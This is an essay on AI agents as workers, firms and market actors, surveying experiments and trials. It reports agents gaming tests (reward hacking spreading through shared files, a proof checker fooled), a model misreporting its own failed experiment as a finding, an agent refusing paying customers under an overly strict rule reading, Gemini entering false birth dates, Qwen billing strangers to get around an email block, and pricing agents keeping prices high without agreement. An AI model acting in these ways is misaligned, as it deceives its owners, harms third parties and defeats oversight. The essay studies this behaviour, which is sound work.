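Copies of one AI model with the same instructions probably have much the same goals, but these needn't be the company's goals. The copies' goals may also diverge once the company specializes them. A copy trained to increase sales could come into conflict with one trained to cut costs, as human departments do.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how AI agents that work together come to break the same rule. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass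 anyway, for example by having its code return the wrong answer for that one case.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

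A third of team members had already cheated in the first round, while the file was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the file also cheated.

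Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the system did not label any work as accepted. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a single cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

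These agents were not in conflict with each other, and their goals may not have conflicted with the company's. Vaid thinks they took the acceptance of a cheat as permission. If so, the company had told its workers two different things, and they believed the one that came with a reward. The accepted cheat also showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not. In either case, the owner gets bad code that the whole team has agreed on.

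The result depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A firm could copy that model instead, which would spread honesty as widely as copying spread cheating in the other teams. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A good record on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how a million copies would behave in other jobs. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments.

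In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs, and some began cheating without the researchers planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to get the checker to accept false proofs. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. According to tbreak, the group "solved" the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained, tbreak also reports, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

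It is harder to measure how far such behavior spreads by contact outside a controlled experiment. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents found suggestions for cheating on a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have cheated without it. Vaid avoids this problem by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

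### Who reads a million reports?

The computer scientist William Waites gives the realist answer to Patel in *Artificial Organisations* (2026). He compares the limit on how much text an AI agent can take in at once to the bounded rationality of people. Organizations divide up work and information because nobody can attend to everything, and Waites thinks groups of AI agents need to do so for the same reason. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, also describes AI agents as pursuing goals with bounded resources, and argues that recurring failures such as runaway computing costs come from missing structure rather than isolated bugs.

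Waites retells Simon's parable of two watchmakers who build watches with a thousand parts. One adds the parts in a single sequence, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever somebody interrupts. The other makes stable pieces of ten parts and then joins them. With a 1 percent chance of interruption at each part, the first watchmaker finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts. The second finishes a ten-part piece nine times out of ten and produces watches roughly 4,000 times as fast. An AI agent that loses track halfway through a long job has the same problem as the first watchmaker, however quickly it works.

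Even with a longer memory, which Patel could propose as a solution, the central AI would need time to read its copies' reports. If a million copies each wrote one page a day and the central AI read one page per second, it would need more than 11 days to read one day's reports. Twelve readers could keep up, but each would know only a twelfth of what had happened and would have to summarize it for the others, much as middle managers do. Patel hopes the central AI could absorb the copies' experience without reading reports, but it would still need a way to decide between two copies that had drawn opposite lessons from the same week.

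Withholding information from an agent is also sometimes useful. Waites built a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts the text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The third agent can't use the sources to fill gaps in the argument, so it notices when the text leaves out something an ordinary reader would need. People can break rules against looking at information, as when a reviewer looks up the author of an anonymous paper, but software can prevent an agent from opening the files.

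The system completed 69 percent of the 474 small tasks it worked on. The checking agent flagged fabrication in 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed. In one case Waites assigned a literature review that the available material could not support. The drafting agent first tried to make things up, but after five rounds of criticism it refused and proposed alternatives.

Waites also reports that quality scores rose by 79 percent on average between the first draft and final acceptance. We should expect some increase, because a project counted as complete only when the reviewing agents were satisfied. He did not compare these results with those of a single agent doing all the work, so we do not know how much of the improvement came from dividing up the information.

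Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result by the economist Zhong that shows why it matters who checks whose work. Suppose half of a firm's decisions start out wrong. An AI agent corrects 90 percent of the errors it sees but spoils 10 percent of the decisions that were right. A human reviewer corrects 60 percent of the errors but spoils 4 percent of the right decisions.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Decisions still wrong |
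|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 10% |
| AI | Copy of the same AI | 10% |
| Human | AI | 10% |
| AI | Human | 7.6% |

Alone, the human is a worse reviewer than the AI and leaves 22 percent of decisions wrong, but the human is the better choice to review last. A second copy of the AI doesn't reduce the number of errors, because it introduces as many as it fixes. A more careful AI could be trained to review last, but the company would then be dividing work among different kinds of workers, as human firms do.

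A group of AI agents can outperform its individual members. Waites cites a 2023 experiment by Du and colleagues in which several models debated a question and sometimes reached the right answer even though all of them had started with a wrong one. Vaid's experiments show that a message can fail to change agents' behavior even when it arrives intact. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the system had not labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent after the same warning if it had.

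Today's agents also lose a lot when they hand work over. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. Losing the bad habit was fortunate, but notes can leave out useful skills too. Patel's copies would exchange much richer information than notes, so they might lose less of both.

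### How good is the worker?

The value of copying an AI worker depends on how well it does the job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and graded the work by the standards it uses for employees.

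The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to replacing them, since the models may have met the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who submitted this work would have to redo it, and a company that assigned the job to a thousand copies of the model might get the same mistake many times.

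Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's failure to recognize its own mistake in October also suggests that Patel's central AI might misjudge which copy's methods should spread. If shareholders hired a copy of the firm's AI to audit the firm, it could miss mistakes for the same reason.

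The gap between AI and people is closing on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5 percent when the index began. Research is harder to automate. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one, and the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The test compared the models with only one human invention.

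Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed. He judges the newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds they still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

None of this refutes Patel, who was writing about AI systems that can do every job. His first step already works for tasks that a model does well enough. Epoch, for example, has partly automated its work on one kind of chart, which it dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

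### When the assumptions are only nearly true

Copying software is cheap, so that assumption needs little defense. The others are at best partly true, and they matter differently to Patel's conclusion.

If AI can do nearly every job, a company can become much larger, but the work that people must still do limits its growth. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the human hours needed to make each unit of a product, and people must do the rest. The same staff can then produce at most ten times as much, however many AI copies the company runs. At 99 percent, the limit is a hundred times as much. The remaining human hours include checking and fixing the AI's work, so a company whose AI produces a good draft of everything may still be well short of 99 percent.

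The same is true of communication. If the first task costs 0.03 to manage, each further task costs 0.03 more than the one before, and buying a task still costs 5.20, the firm does 173 tasks itself instead of 5. So even with slightly imperfect coordination, Patel can be right that AI firms will be much larger than human ones. But the firm still buys the 174th task, so it does not absorb the whole economy. It would do so only if the cost of managing another task never reached the cost of buying it.

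The assumption of shared interests is the one where small errors matter most. If each of a thousand agents, working independently, has a 0.1 percent chance of cheating on a given day, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will cheat that day. In a human firm with separate offices, the cheating might not spread. But in one of Vaid's experiments, the share of agents who cheated rose from 44 to 96 percent when a single accepted cheat appeared in the shared file. If a firm's agents respond like that, one cheat can lead most of them to cheat, even if almost none would have done so independently.

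Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the team before any acceptance does. A firm could also divide its agents into groups that cannot read each other's files. This would slow the spread of cheats and good ideas equally, and Patel expected the free exchange of ideas to be one of the AI firm's main advantages over human firms.

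## AI agents running businesses and trading in markets

AI agents could also lower the transaction costs of using markets, which, by Coase's reasoning, would give firms less reason to grow. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (a 2025 book chapter, since revised), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them, all at very low cost.

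### What happens when deals become cheap

A homeowner who needs a plumber might call only two before picking one, because each call takes fifteen minutes. An AI agent could ask forty for quotes, book the best one, and follow up if he doesn't arrive. Since running the agent costs almost nothing, it could also negotiate for a tenant with dozens of landlords at once, starting eighteen months before the move.

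Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first where they already hire human agents, as in real estate. Selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools and the layout, and may not be able to say how much each matters.

Agents might also make practical some markets that are now too much work for people. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match workers with jobs. Each worker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and this continues until nobody has another application to make. No worker and employer would then both prefer each other to their own matches. But workers have to rank the jobs and employers have to rank the workers, and hardly anyone would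 rank 1,000 jobs. An agent that knew a worker's tastes could write the ranking.

Making deals easier to arrange also creates new problems. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and there are 100 jobs. Writing an application takes an evening, so each person applies for the five jobs that suit them best, and each employer gets about five applications and reads them all. If agents write the applications, everyone can apply for all 100 jobs, and an employer with time to read ten will leave 90 unread. Economists call this congestion, and no applicant can end it alone by applying for fewer jobs. An application also no longer shows that the applicant especially wants the job.

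One remedy is to charge fees. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social networks may have to charge for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for visiting. Fees may therefore replace some of the transaction costs that agents remove.

Sellers may also hide part of the price. A shop could list a lamp at 24 and add a fee of 8 at checkout, so an agent that compares list prices would choose that shop over one that openly charges 30. A better agent would compare totals at checkout, but the shop would then have a reason to hide the fee somewhere else.

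Price differences mostly persisted after the internet made prices easy to compare, although many economists had expected them to disappear. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they still gave up a lot by spending an hour searching. AI agents would remove that obstacle to price competition, but others would remain. When shoppers can find exactly what they want, each seller has fewer close rivals and may be able to charge more. And in Diamond's search model, sellers charge the full monopoly price if every buyer has to pay even a tiny amount for a second quote, so prices can be much higher when search is nearly free than when it is completely free.

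It also matters who controls the agent. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent that a platform lends to its customers a "bowling-shoe" agent. Such an agent may know the platform well, but the platform can use it to steer customers. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, must rank well-known merchants first, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent puts well-known merchants first as it gains ad accounts*. Customers who bring their own agent avoid this, but the platform can shut that agent out. Amazon blocks Muse, as Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues*, reports. (Andrey Fradkin, one of the economists who wrote the chapter, works for Amazon.)

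Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect open, which seems right because they identify opposing forces but do not measure them. Even without transaction costs, the Coase theorem would imply only that people reach the most valuable arrangement, not that they share the gain. For example, an AI agent may save its owner an hour of haggling but reveal to the seller that she would pay up to 45. The seller could then charge her 45, leaving her no benefit from the purchase.

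### Fifteen real businesses

On November 30, 2026, three leading AI models each started five businesses in a trial run by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents manage businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each business got $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, email and web hosting. The agents could not contact strangers to sell them things, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

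All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each one's sales and losses. The costs are these losses plus the revenue that Faisal reports.

| Model | Sales | Revenue ($) | Costs ($) | Average loss per business ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 0 | 447 | 89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | 698 | 1,711 | 203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 128 | 1,410 | 256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, so the model that sold nothing won. Astra spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule too strictly. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. The Chinese report *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) adds that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

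Astra had hardly tested demand for its products, and would presumably have been just as cautious in a market where it could have made money. But the models that tried harder to sell lost more, so an economist who saw only the results might say that Astra behaved as if it knew the demand. Astra did not follow its own conclusion very well, though. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and beaten all 15 businesses.

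Claude's problem was the cost of finding customers. All 12 sales came through Google ads. Claude's businesses spent about $156 per sale, much of it on advertising, and took in about $63. One of them, which printed funeral programs, made two sales worth $338 and still lost $503. Only 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, Claude's five businesses would together have lost about $70 instead of $1,013, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill.

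The models also differed in what they would do for a sale. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date. An owner would not see this difference in the accounts alone.

The trial shows that these models could not start a business and make it profitable within 77 hours under these rules. It doesn't show that they are worse at this than people, who also often lose money in the first three days of a business. It is also weak evidence of how the models compare, because only three models managed the 15 businesses, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. One large order could have changed the ranking. The figures leave out the cost of running the models, so the real losses were larger.

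A trial with looser rules went worse. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a startup gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 real visitors and had no revenue apart from $5 that one model paid itself. When email services blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many emails, it billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered so that the payment company would email them on the model's behalf. Grok 4.5 wrote to job seekers up to three times a day, according to one of them.

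Bottleneck Labs canceled all the invoices and stopped both models when people complained, so its own decisions partly explain the lack of revenue. The trial is better evidence of how messages that are easy to send can burden other people. Sending another email took the agents almost no effort, but someone had to read it.

### A software company for 500 simulated days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI models each run a software company in a simulated market for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Each model set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large clients. It could search the company's records but could not see how satisfied customers were or how much they would pay. Rivals kept improving their products, and customers' tastes changed.

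Chen and colleagues gave 16 models three attempts each. They also wrote a simple program that kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted the company's computing capacity to match recent use.

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run ($ million) | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 15.8 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.6 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 2 of 3 |
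| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.4 | 0 of 3 |

The other 12 models also finished below $1 million in their best run, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. In all, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that the simple program beat nearly all the models, but in the revised paper it beats all of them.

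The comparison between the program and the models is not quite fair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program and reported the best, while each model had three attempts and could not learn from one to the next. The program's success therefore supports Cyert and March, whose firms also run on fixed routines, less than it seems to. The winning rules resemble Alchian's surviving travelers, who happened to choose the road with gas stations. The program might do much worse in a simulation where different customers were worth pursuing.

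The better models learned something about their customers. Claude Fable 5 spent 88 percent of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, which rivals were slower to copy. It forecast its cash under several assumptions and was still revising its plans near the end. Claude Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early but had none by the middle of the simulation, and it then paid its expenses from savings.

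Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that a company could end with at most $2.2 billion. Claude Fable 5's best run reached about 0.6 percent of that. But they assume that the company serves all 26 groups of customers at the highest prices they would support, which no manager could do without knowing what the simulation hides. Demsetz would have objected to comparing a real manager with this ideal one. The simple program is a more useful standard because someone has run it.

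All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's chance events, so the results describe one simulated market. They also depend on the software around the model. Two of the models behaved very differently when Chen and colleagues ran them in other software. The original software erased each model's working memory at the start of every week, except for a file of notes that the model kept.

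### Why real markets look harder

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its capital by 11 in its best run of CEO-Bench. It also does well in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending machine for a year, and ends with $9,619 on average. But in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the same model had 24 hours to promote a real phone app. It gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

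Part of the contrast comes from how researchers report results. CEO-Bench ranks each model by its best run, while Andon Labs averaged all the businesses each model started. Most contestants in CEO-Bench lost money too.

The short length of the real trials explains some of the rest. They lasted one to three days. In a 50-day version of CEO-Bench, no model finished with more money than it started with, because a company has to pay for advertising and research before it earns anything from them.

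The most important difference may be in how businesses find customers. In CEO-Bench, a company that doubles its advertising can expect about twice as many potential customers, other things equal. Each of these idealized agents compares the product's quality with its price and subscribes if the product is good enough. No potential customer is lost because they haven't heard of the company. In Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour trial, GPT-5.6 Sol made several sensible changes to the app and then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people.

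Simulations can also make supply difficult. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes suppliers that try to cheat the vending business. Chen and colleagues warn that the language model playing the supplier in earlier vending simulations may reward promises that a real supplier would not believe.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. Running the 15 businesses for six months would show how much the short deadline mattered. Researchers could also keep the deadline but send each business a steady stream of interested visitors. If the businesses then made a profit, finding customers was the main obstacle.

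### The shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, comes close to that second test. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of it in 2025. The customers were already in the building and could write to the shop when they wanted something.

The shop lost money at first. Anthropic reported that the model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let employees talk it into discounts. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were employees, the model agreed to end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

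In the next phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper gave fewer discounts, but the chief executive still approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both were Claude models, and a supervisor with the same tendencies as the shopkeeper is a weak check. Anthropic thought that procedures helped more, such as requiring the shopkeeper to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This is consistent with Simon's view that managers have limited attention and benefit from set procedures.

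By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, thought the business was running so well that it had become "a bit boring". He told Fortune (2026) that he doubted people could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and his comparison was not based on an experiment in which people ran the same shop.

The project lasted far longer than the other real trials, and suggests that an AI agent can learn to handle stock and prices when customers are nearby. But people still did some of the work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, says that agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, while Andon Labs could restock the machines for a fee. Many customers worked on AI and enjoyed trying to trick the agents, which probably made the agents' job harder, but the agents did not have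 to pay to reach them.

### When both sides use agents

If shoppers also used AI agents, businesses might not need to win people's attention. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, to study this. Some agents in it shop for customers, and others represent businesses such as restaurants. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay.

The best models came close to the most valuable matches when the search tool showed them suitable businesses, but they did worse as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so speed gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality did.

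Suppose two restaurants can make the same meal at a cost of 10. One charges 20 and replies at once, and the other charges 15 and replies a few seconds later. If 100 of 110 agents accept the first offer they receive and the other 10 choose the lower price, the faster restaurant earns 1,000 and the cheaper one earns 50. The cheaper restaurant would do better to buy a faster computer than to cut its price again.

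Lower search costs don't bring prices down unless agents compare offers. An agent that accepts the first offer behaves as if a second quote were too expensive, even if it is free. Gode and Sunder's random traders did well in a different kind of market, a double auction where everyone could see the best bid and the best offer.

The customers and businesses in this market were invented, and the models are now more than a year old. A developer could also tell an agent to collect five offers before choosing. The experiment is best taken as a warning that agents can fail to use free information, and researchers could easily repeat it with newer models.

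### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can use AI to set prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published an experiment in which two simple programs competed in a simulated market. Each program recorded how much it had earned from each price, given the prices both had charged in the previous round. It mostly chose the price that had worked best, and sometimes tried another at random. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

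Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds.

The textbook product shows why this response keeps prices up. Suppose two shops each pay 10 a unit and both charge 30. They share 40 sales, and each earns 400 a round. A shop that cuts its price to 29 takes all the customers and earns 798. If the other shop responds with a price war that brings both prices down to 10 for the next round, the first shop earns nothing in that round. Its total for the two rounds is 798, compared with 800 if it had kept its price at 30, so even a one-round price war makes the cut unprofitable.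 Programs here only need to see each other's prices to cooperate, whereas those in Tennenholtz's game could cooperate because they read each other's code.

Prices can also stay high without any punishment. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in 2023 that it may be enough for one shop to change its prices faster than the other. A shop that updates its prices once a week has little to gain from a price cut if it knows that its rival's program will respond within the hour.

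Some evidence from German gas stations helps answer two objections that critics could raise to the 2020 experiment: that no real shop would let a program experiment for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and that real markets change too much in the meantime. Many of the stations began using pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues found that where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both had adopted it. The stations did not disclose which ones used the software, so the researchers had to infer it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

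Language models don't need the long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that when GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a similar simulated market, it soon arrived at prices well above the competitive level. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. The researchers found signs in the model's written plans that it was avoiding price cuts because they could start a price war.

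GPT-4 is now an old model, and a market with two sellers and fixed demand is very favorable to high prices. A new seller could undercut both. These experiments therefore show that pricing agents can keep prices high without an agreement, but not that they usually will. This is still a problem for competition law, which in most countries forbids firms to agree on prices but allows each firm to charge a high price independently.

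A regulator with access to a shop's pricing agent could run a copy of it in a simulation, cut the rival's price and watch how the agent responds. Investigators of human cartels don't have this advantage, because they can't rerun a manager's decisions to see what he would have done if a rival had cut its price.
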